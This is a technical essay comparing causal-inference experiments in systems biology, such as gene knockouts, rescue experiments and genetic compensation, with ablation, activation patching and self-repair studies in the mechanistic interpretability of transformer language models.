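# Causal inference methods from systems biology in neural network interpretability

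## How biologists and interpretability researchers study large networks

Systems biologists study how the molecular parts of a cell work together, and mechanistic interpretability researchers study how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Both want to know which parts cause which behaviour, and both face networks with far more parts than anyone can follow by eye. Biologists have worked on this problem for longer. They disable genes and watch what changes, screen thousands of genes in a single experiment, and use the responses to reconstruct how the genes are connected. Interpretability researchers run similar experiments on the internal parts of language models. They took some of these methods from biology and seem to have reinvented others.

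### Genes and gene regulatory networks

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. To express a gene, the cell copies it into RNA and then usually builds a protein from the copy. The gene's expression level is the amount of RNA or protein this produces. Some proteins bind to DNA and raise or lower the expression of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a directed graph of these influences, with a node for each gene and an arrow from each gene to the genes whose expression it raises or lowers.

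Biologists cannot directly observe the arrows in a cell's network, so they infer them from phenotypes, which are observable characteristics such as whether the cell survives, how fast it grows, and how much RNA each gene produces. To do this, they perturb the cell with a knockout, which disables a gene completely, or a knockdown, which only reduces its activity. Markowetz (2009), in *How to understand the cell by breaking it*, reviewed large experiments of this kind and called the gap between the phenotypes and the underlying network the main problem in analysing them. For example, one protein often activates another by attaching a phosphate group to it. That step may leave the amount of RNA unchanged, so a biologist who measures only RNA can miss it.

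### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between input and output, the model carries a long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

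Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (researchers say that it "attends" to the positions with large weights), and it carries information from those positions to the current one. If $x_i$ is the residual stream before attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer, the layer changes the stream to

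$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's output and run the later layers on the result. The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Individual neurons are inconvenient units of study because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible if only a few of the concepts are active at once. Much recent work therefore replaces neurons with features, which are directions in the activations that researchers treat as single variables. To find them, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that reconstructs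 the model's activations through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units can be active at a time. Each unit in the middle layer corresponds to one direction.

The reconstruction is far from perfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, cites a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million units. When the reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The review also notes that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

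Researchers who study a neural network have every weight and activation on a computer, whereas biologists have no such complete record of a cell. Even so, a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to explain what a network does. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the study of brains with the study of artificial networks, point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Scale adds to the difficulty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to trace the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

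### Observation, intervention and the do-operation

Researchers can make progress without reading the whole diagram by looking for parts whose activity goes along with a behaviour. Such data are observational, meaning they come from a system left alone, while interventional data come from a system in which the experimenter has changed something. *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* gives an example of each from a signalling pathway in cells: the activity of two proteins, Raf and MEK, rises and falls together (observational), and targeting Raf with the gene-editing tool CRISPR lowers the activity of a third protein, ERK (interventional).

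The difference matters because of confounding. Suppose a biologist measures genes A and B in thousands of cells and finds that B's expression tends to be high where A's is high. A may raise B, B may raise A, or a third, unmeasured gene C may raise both while neither A nor B affects the other. In the last case, C is a confounder.

A structural causal model states such possibilities exactly. It consists of a list of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. An arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. Here is the confounded case with made-up numbers, where each noise term $\varepsilon$ is independent and normally distributed with variance 1:

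$$C = 10 + \varepsilon_C, \qquad A = C + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = C + \varepsilon_B.$$

And here is a model in which A really does raise B, with noise variances of 2 and 1.5:

$$A = 10 + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}A + \varepsilon_B.$$

In both models, A and B each have mean 10 and variance 2, and their correlation is one half. Their joint distribution is identical in the two models, so we cannot distinguish the models however many undisturbed cells we measure. In causal inference terms, the effect of A on B is not identifiable from these data.

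The do-operation is the formal version of an experiment. Writing $do(A=0)$ means replacing the equation for A with the constant 0 and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the confounded model, B still averages 10, because nothing B depends on has changed. In the model where A raises B, the average of B falls to 5. So $P(B \mid do(A=0))$, the distribution of B when an experimenter forces A to zero, is a different quantity from $P(B \mid A=0)$, the distribution of B among cells where A happened to be zero.

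Forcing A to zero does not, however, distinguish confounding from B raising A, because B stays at 10 in both cases. The biologist has to intervene on B as well to tell them apart. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* states the general rule that intervening on one node changes another only if a directed path runs from the first to the second. Monneret, Jaffrézic and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of marginal causal relationships in gene networks*, used this asymmetry in a statistical method that combines data from undisturbed cells with data from a knockout of a single gene. In simulations, the method accurately separated the genes downstream of the knockout from those upstream or merely correlated with it.

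A gene knockout is a physical attempt at $do(A=0)$, and *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* describes it that way. The paper also gives some evidence of how informative knockouts are. On DREAM5, a benchmark for reconstructing gene networks, leaving out the knockout data cut the overall score of a method called PORTIA by 44.7%, even though the data covered knockouts of only about 1% of the genes. However, Markowetz points out that treating a real perturbation as a do-operation idealizes it, by assuming that it affects only one gene and that the experimenter controls its strength. Off-target effects break the first assumption, and knockdowns of unknown efficiency break the second.

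The notation carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write $do(h := \tilde{h})$ for replacing the activations $h$ at some layer with chosen values $\tilde{h}$ and running the rest of the model. Their worked example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at a layer predict refusal, that layer may be producing it, but an earlier layer may equally well encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations can separate these cases. Even then, in their view, the researcher may conclude only that editing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal.

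A neural network is already a structural causal model in a sense, since each activation is a known function of its inputs. But that model has as many variables as the network has activations, and it explains nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers want a much smaller causal model that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

### The sentence about Mary and John

A small task called indirect object identification (IOI) has become a standard test case for this kind of work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated many such sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names,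 places and objects.

Their main score is the logit margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Since a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a margin of $m$ makes "Mary" $e^m$ times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, a ratio of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably lower because of a stricter scoring rule or different prompts. The paper uses IOI partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

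A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something close to this with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John". The three name-mover heads at the end of the chain then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. These are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

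Several kinds of evidence indicate that these three heads move names. Wang and colleagues found the heads with a form of activation patching. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for the heads where this lowered the margin most. On average, the name movers place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The attention figure alone would be weak evidence, since Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns often mislead, but the patching result shows that these heads causally affect the answer.

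### Borrowed words and borrowed methods

Wang and colleagues call removing a head a "knockout", and they defend studying one narrow task in one small model by comparing it to biologists' work on model organisms. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) had already spelled out this comparison. The paper studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. The paper investigated whether these heads account for in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text.

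Olsson and colleagues move from observation to intervention, much as a biologist would. Across dozens of models, they found that induction heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning jumped. They noted a possible confounder. Models might first learn to combine layers at this point, which would make both induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. So they altered the design of the model to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also deleted individual heads from small models, which they describe in an appendix as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment in biology".

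The paper's connection to biology is loose. Its reference list contains no genetics, so it borrowed only a comparison and the term "knockout". The term is now established, and *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses it as an ordinary technical term, with a formula for replacing activations with zero or an average.

Other interpretability work has adopted a procedure from biology. Markowetz described most analysis of rich phenotypes as "guilt by association," meaning that genes whose loss produces similar effects probably have similar functions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies the same logic, under the same name, to the components of a neural network. It groups components by how they respond to changes in the data, citing the biological practice of sorting genes into modules by how their expression changes across conditions.

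Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells as the building blocks of a larger system. They caution against taking this comparison too literally because features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

The two fields' shared vocabulary is poor evidence that a method from biology will work on neural networks. Many of the techniques in Markowetz's review exist because biologists see only the distant effects of a perturbation and have to infer the hidden steps in between, whereas anyone with a copy of a language model can record those steps. Other difficulties seem to occur in both fields, such as the tendency of remaining parts to compensate for a missing one. So for each method, it helps to ask what problem biologists designed it to solve and whether neural networks have that problem too.

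## Removing one part at a time

To learn what a gene does, biologists usually start by removing it (a knockout) or reducing its expression (a knockdown), then look for a change in phenotype. If one appears, they put a working version of the gene back and check whether the phenotype returns to normal, which is called a rescue. *Efficient CRISPR-rAAV engineering of endogenous genes to study protein function* describes this classical sequence for mammalian cells. A common way to knock down a gene is RNA interference (RNAi), in which short RNA molecules make the cell destroy the gene's RNA before it can be translated into protein. Biologists also do the opposite and make a cell overexpress a gene, so that it produces far more of the gene's protein than usual.

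Each of these steps has a counterpart in a neural network. Ablating a component corresponds to a knockout, halving its output to a knockdown, and copying its original value back into the ablated model to a rescue. Overexpression corresponds to steering, in which a researcher amplifies a component to push the model's behaviour in some direction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an example from a model that writes about images. Multiplying the output of the model's colour-related heads by 5 filled its descriptions with colour terms, and multiplying it by −1 removed colour from them entirely. Multiplying by −1 has no equivalent in a cell, since a gene cannot have negative expression.

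Ablating part of a neural network is fast and exactly reversible. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 models in their work on induction heads. But removal is harder to define in a model than in a cell. A cell without a gene doesn't make the protein, whereas the later layers of a transformer always receive some vector from every head. No particular vector represents a missing head, so the researcher has to choose one to substitute.

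### What to put in place of the missing part

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the usual choices formally. Write $h(x)$ for a component's output on input $x$, and $M(x,a)$ for the model's output when the researcher replaces $h(x)$ with $a$. The three standard replacements are:

- **Zero ablation:** $a = 0$.
- **Mean ablation:** $a = \mathbb{E}[h(X')]$, the component's average output over inputs for the task.
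- **Resample ablation:** $a = h(x')$, its output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this. Mean ablation assumes that the average of normal outputs is fairly normal, which is false if, for example, a head switches between two very different vectors. Resample ablation uses a value the model produces, but that value carries information about the wrong input.

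The choice of ablation also affects what the experiment measures. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a fixed average and a part that varies with the input, $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. A head that adds the same vector for every input may therefore look vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation.

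Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals they never met in training. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

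$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so $a^*$ deletes just as much as zero does. Any additional damage under zero ablation must come from spoofing.

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component's output with the optimal constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. So most of the damage the standard methods measured there came from the replacement value itself. The optimal constant is fitted to the task to minimize damage, so no replacement that ignores the input can do less.

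Other experiments suggest that the choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the damage from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher in most of the models. However, the average activation in those models was almost exactly zero, so the two ablations were nearly the same intervention. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

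Even values from real runs can combine into something the model never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues also built small examples in which the abnormal activation switched on a normally inactive pathway, which produced the behaviour the researcher was hoping to see. They found abnormal activations under several common methods in real models, but demonstrated the misleading pathways only in synthetic ones.

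### Off-target effects

Biologists have a related problem with CRISPR, which uses a short guide RNA to bring a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme sometimes cuts similar stretches elsewhere. RNAi can also affect genes it was not meant to target. *Off-target effects of siRNA specific for GFP* shows that an RNA commonly used as a control lowers the expression of some of the cells' own genes, even though it targets a fluorescent-protein gene that the cells do not naturally have.

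Researchers usually deal with off-target effects by disrupting the same gene in several ways. *The Rise of CRISPR/Cas for Genome Editing in Stem Cells* recommends using several guide RNAs for each target. These guides share few unintended targets, so a phenotype that all of them produce probably comes from disrupting the intended gene.

An ablation has no off-target effects in the literal sense, because the researcher overwrites only the chosen numbers. Problems come from the replacement value and how it affects later layers. Trying several replacement values is the counterpart of trying several guide RNAs in a CRISPR experiment, but I would trust it less if the values are close together or all abnormal, because they can then share the same error.

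A perturbation can also give a misleading result even when it hits its intended target. *Considerations and practical implications of performing a phenotypic CRISPR/Cas survival screen* describes a search for genes whose loss would protect cells from DUX4, a toxic protein involved in a muscle disease. The cells made DUX4 only when an artificial switch turned it on. Some knockouts kept cells alive, but they did so by weakening the switch, so the cells made less DUX4. The researchers noticed this because they had put a fluorescent protein under the control of the same switch, and it also dimmed.

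### Necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching gives the researcher more control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen respect. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that handle the person's identity, but it will miss those that establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts need them equally.

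Patching can go in either direction. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary. In denoising, the researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it.

The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose components A and B feed a third component, C, which produces the behaviour. C could be an AND gate, which needs both inputs, or an OR gate, which needs at least one. In this table, 1 means a clean input or a working behaviour, and 0 means a corrupted input or a failure.

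| Experiment | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the AND gate, noising either input breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both A and B, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it. With the OR gate, noising one input at a time finds neither, while denoising finds both. Noising A alone leaves the inputs in the same state as denoising B alone, so these two tests differ only in whether the researcher compares the result with the clean run or the corrupted one.

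A network can behave like an OR gate just by adding contributions and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the contributions of two heads add up to more than 4. Each head contributes 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, so the totals are 10 and 2. Patching one clean head into the corrupted run raises the total to 6, which restores the correct answer. Zeroing one head in the clean run leaves 5, which is still enough. A researcher would therefore judge each head decisive from patching alone and dispensable from ablation alone.

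Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the effect of patching a component doesn't limit the effect of ablating it, or vice versa, in an idealized model where contributions add up. Patching a component changes the total by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs (here 4), while ablating it changes the total by its whole contribution on the current input (here 5 or 1).

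Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They ran both kinds of patching, then assigned connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to "ADDER" gates, whose inputs contribute separately. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing the second connection made little further difference. For OR gates, removing one connection did almost nothing, while for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

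This is partly a consistency check, since the researchers had used similar interventions to sort the connections. A more informative result is that the OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, while the AND gates joined components with different functions.

Chen and colleagues also explain why automated searches can give unstable results. Many searches remove connections one by one and keep only those whose removal does harm. At an OR gate, such a search discards the first input it tests and keeps the other, which has now become essential. The resulting circuit therefore contains only one of two equivalent inputs, and which one it contains depends on the order of testing.

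Calling a component "sufficient" can also mislead, because denoising it may restore the answer even if it could not do the task alone. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean value already contains the result of the head's copying.

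### A census of 22 models

Testing every component this way takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to predict from a model's weights which parts matter. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested whether this is possible for a conspicuous kind of component in 16 text models and 6 models trained on DNA sequences.

The models use gated MLP layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies two signals. Each row of the layer's final weight matrix determines what the layer adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. The output of a few "high-gain" rows reaches values many times larger than that of a typical row in the same layer. Earlier work had shown that deleting a single weight in such a row can ruin a language model.

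The researchers chose one high-gain row per model as the candidate before measuring any damage, and drew five random rows from the same layer as controls. They changed one row at a time, halving its weights in one test and setting them to zero in another. They defined damage as the percentage change in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data.

Ablating the candidate at half strength did more damage than ablating the median control in 18 of the 22 models, and ablating it fully did so in 20. The effect on loss ranged from −0.79% (a slight improvement) to +698.87%. The paper's methods section also reports a 13.2% fall in loss for the candidate in DNABERT-2, a DNA model, which is inconsistent with this range. The median gap between candidate and controls was 0.88 percentage points, so in most models the candidate row mattered only slightly more than the controls.

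Could the weights have predicted which candidates were catastrophic? For each row $k$, the researchers combined all the weights that determine its output into one matrix,

$$U_k = \sum_i d_{k,i}\, g_i u_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two weight vectors that feed hidden unit $i$, and $d_{k,i}$ is the weight from that unit to the row. They measured the matrix's overall size and how far a single direction dominates it, $q_1 = \sigma_1^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, where the $\sigma_j$ are its singular values.

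Dominance was essentially unrelated to damage, with a rank correlation of 0.074. Size had a correlation of 0.441 with damage across all the models, but this disappeared among the ten text decoders, which predict the next token and were all scored the same way. Ablating the five largest other rows in each candidate's layer was nearly harmless, with a median effect of 0.11%.

Models differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared rows within a single layer, ablating 36 rows in each of two models. They chose rows across the full range of activation ratios (a row's peak output divided by that of the median row in that layer). Among the 21 rows with ratios below 5, the cut-off for calling a row high-gain, the ratio did not usefully predict damage. Among the 15 rows above it, higher ratios generally went with more damage, with rank correlations of 0.639 in GENERator, a DNA model, and 0.975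 in SmolLM2, a text model. The researchers decided to analyse the two groups separately only after seeing the data, although the cut-off already existed.

Even above the cut-off, the ratio did not predict how severe the damage would be. In SmolLM2, ablating the row with the highest ratio raised the loss by 698.9%. Ablating the second-ranked row raised it by 2.2%, and ablating the fourth-ranked row raised it by 287.2%. A researcher who tested only the top-ranked row in the layer would have missed another catastrophic row.

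### Rescue in GENERator

Damage after a gene is disrupted does not by itself show that losing the gene caused it. Reversing the damage by adding the gene back, called a rescue, is stronger evidence, but the added gene often produces far too much protein, which can create a false rescue. *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*, on a knockdown method for fish embryos, therefore recommends repeating a successful rescue with RNA that encodes no working protein. If that RNA also restores the normal phenotype, the missing gene is not the explanation. *Modelling human genetic disorders in Xenopus tropicalis* warns that a failed rescue is also ambiguous.

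Tzanakakis and colleagues ran a rescue experiment on the high-gain row in GENERator. The row's output peaks at the special marker at the start of a sequence, so they removed and restored its contribution at particular positions.

| Contribution of the row | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6.385 |
| Removed everywhere | 8.754 |
| Removed only at the opening marker | 8.722 |
| Removed everywhere except the opening marker | 6.386 |
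| Removed everywhere, then restored at the opening marker | 6.386 |
| Removed everywhere, then restored at another position | 8.754 |

Restoring the contribution at the marker reversed $(8.754 - 6.386)/(8.754 - 6.385) \approx 0.9996$ of the damage, while restoring it elsewhere reversed none. The restoration elsewhere is a control, like the non-working RNA in the zebrafish experiments, and shows that the effect depends on where the contribution is restored.

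The fourth and fifth conditions are the same calculation, so their agreement checks the code but adds no evidence. In a cell they would be different experiments, because a cell can change between losing a gene and getting it back. Rescue in the model also avoids the problem of excess protein, because the researchers put back exactly the value they had removed. Rescue seems to transfer very well to models and may work better there than in cells, but this result concerns only one row in one model.

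### What a single ablation supports

Ablating the same row lowered the share of the DNA letters G and C in the sequences GENERator generated, from about 42% to 31%, but this doesn't show that the row controls that share. When the researchers replaced the row with a random direction, scaled to cause about the same loss, the share fell in the same way. The fall seems to accompany severe damage at this point in the network, whatever the row had learned. They tried only one random direction, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.

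If ablating a component harms performance, this shows only that replacing its output with a particular value changes a particular measure on particular inputs, as in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues. The change includes every effect that passes through later components. The result does not identify the component's function or show that the component belongs to the only circuit for the task. For example, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, and found that circuits from the same model performed the same computation even when their connections differed.

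An ablation that does no damage is even weaker evidence about a component's role than one that does. The component may be one input to an OR gate, or other parts may have compensated for its loss. In DNABERT-2, removing either of two rows alone does little damage, but removing both does a great deal.

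## What happens when other parts compensate

Geneticists also find that removing an apparently important gene often does no visible harm. One reason is that many genes have duplicates. Weitzman's *Generating robustness* describes how Zhenglong Gu and colleagues analyzed nearly all the yeast strains that lack a single gene, and found that deleting a gene was less often harmful if the yeast had a duplicate of it. Biologists call this buffering, meaning that something else in the cell keeps the phenotype close to normal.

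A duplicate gene can replace a lost one without changing its activity, if it was already making enough protein for both. In genetic compensation, by contrast, the cell responds to the loss by changing the expression of other genes. A cell doesn't always respond this way, even when it has a gene that could replace the lost one. Zebrafish have two related muscle genes, smyd1a and smyd1b. According to *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart*, extra smyd1a repairs the muscles of fish that lack smyd1b, but these fish do not raise their expression of smyd1a on their own.

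### Knockouts and knockdowns of the same gene

*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) traces the first report of compensation for a knockout to yeast in 1969. Interest revived when biologists noticed that knockouts and knockdowns of the same gene often gave different phenotypes. The obvious suspicion was that the knockdowns had off-target effects.

*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) examines egfl7, a zebrafish gene active in blood vessels. Fish with a disabling mutation in the gene looked normal, but embryos injected with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that knocks the gene down, had severe blood vessel defects.

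If the morpholino had caused its damage by affecting other genes, it should have harmed the mutants as much as their normal siblings. The mutants were less sensitive to it, so most of the damage probably came from losing egfl7. The researchers then compared RNA and proteins in the two groups and found a set of genes whose expression rose only in the mutants. Some of these genes could rescue the knockdown embryos. A different kind of knockdown, which uses CRISPR to obstruct the copying of the gene into RNA, also caused severe defects without raising the expression of the compensating genes.

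*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* cites a similar result for the muscle gene actc1b. Mutants have very mild muscle defects because a related gene becomes more active. This doesn't happen in knockdown embryos, which have severe muscle disease.

The destruction of faulty RNA seems to trigger compensation. Many mutations put a stop signal too early in a gene's RNA, and cells destroy such RNA as a form of quality control. In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) disabled a gene needed for this process, and compensation disappeared. They also found evidence that the missing protein is not the trigger. When they injected normal RNA for the missing gene into several kinds of mutant, the compensating genes stayed just as active.

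Injecting healthy embryos with RNA designed to decay quickly also raised the expression of related genes, even though none of the embryos' own genes were damaged. Mutants that made no RNA from the damaged gene compensated weakly or not at all, and their defects were more severe. For example, deleting the whole egfl7 gene caused the blood vessel defects that the original mutation had not.

In three kinds of mouse cell, at least half of the genes with sequences similar to the destroyed RNA became more active in response, compared with at most 21% of the other genes. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects the decay of RNA outside the cell nucleus to the activity of genes inside it. In *New insights into a hidden process that protects cells from harmful mutations*, Zia (2026) explains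 the proposed mechanism, in which fragments of the destroyed RNA carry a sequence that guides ILF3 to matching genes.

Compensation does not explain every disagreement between knockouts and knockdowns. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that off-target and toxic effects of morpholinos are often responsible, and that compensation can be present in older fish but absent in younger ones. Still, these experiments mean that a mild knockout phenotype is weak evidence that a gene is unimportant, because the phenotype reflects both the loss of the gene and the cell's response to how the biologist disabled it.

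### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the Mary-and-John task. To check whether they had missed any name-mover heads, they ablated all three known ones together, and the logit margin fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29. "Mary" was still about 10 times as probable as "John", compared with 13 times before.

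After the ablation, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affected the logits and found new ones. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers", though only four closely resembled the original name movers. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers raised these eight heads' combined direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the name movers while holding the eight heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do compensate for part of the loss. Preventing the 1.11 rise lowered the margin by only about half that amount, which suggests that other parts adjusted too.

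Researchers distinguish a head's direct effect on a logit from its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit, with all other parts unchanged. The total effect also includes every change that ablating the head causes in later layers. Self-repair can make the total effect smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also break later layers that rely on the head.

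McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They gave it prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and applied resample ablation to one layer at a time. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the answer's logit, also lowered it less. They named the first of these changes after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. The model usually compensated only in part.

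Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any of them. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, and the model still showed self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups came from dropout, which might still contribute to those in GPT-2.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) then explained part of the repair in GPT-2 small. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the name movers by lowering the logit of a name that the model is already predicting. When the name movers are removed, these "negative heads" have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit by less. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attended more to a name when the name movers had not already copied it.

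These studies had used narrow tasks or ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

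Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with no other parts after it,

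$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

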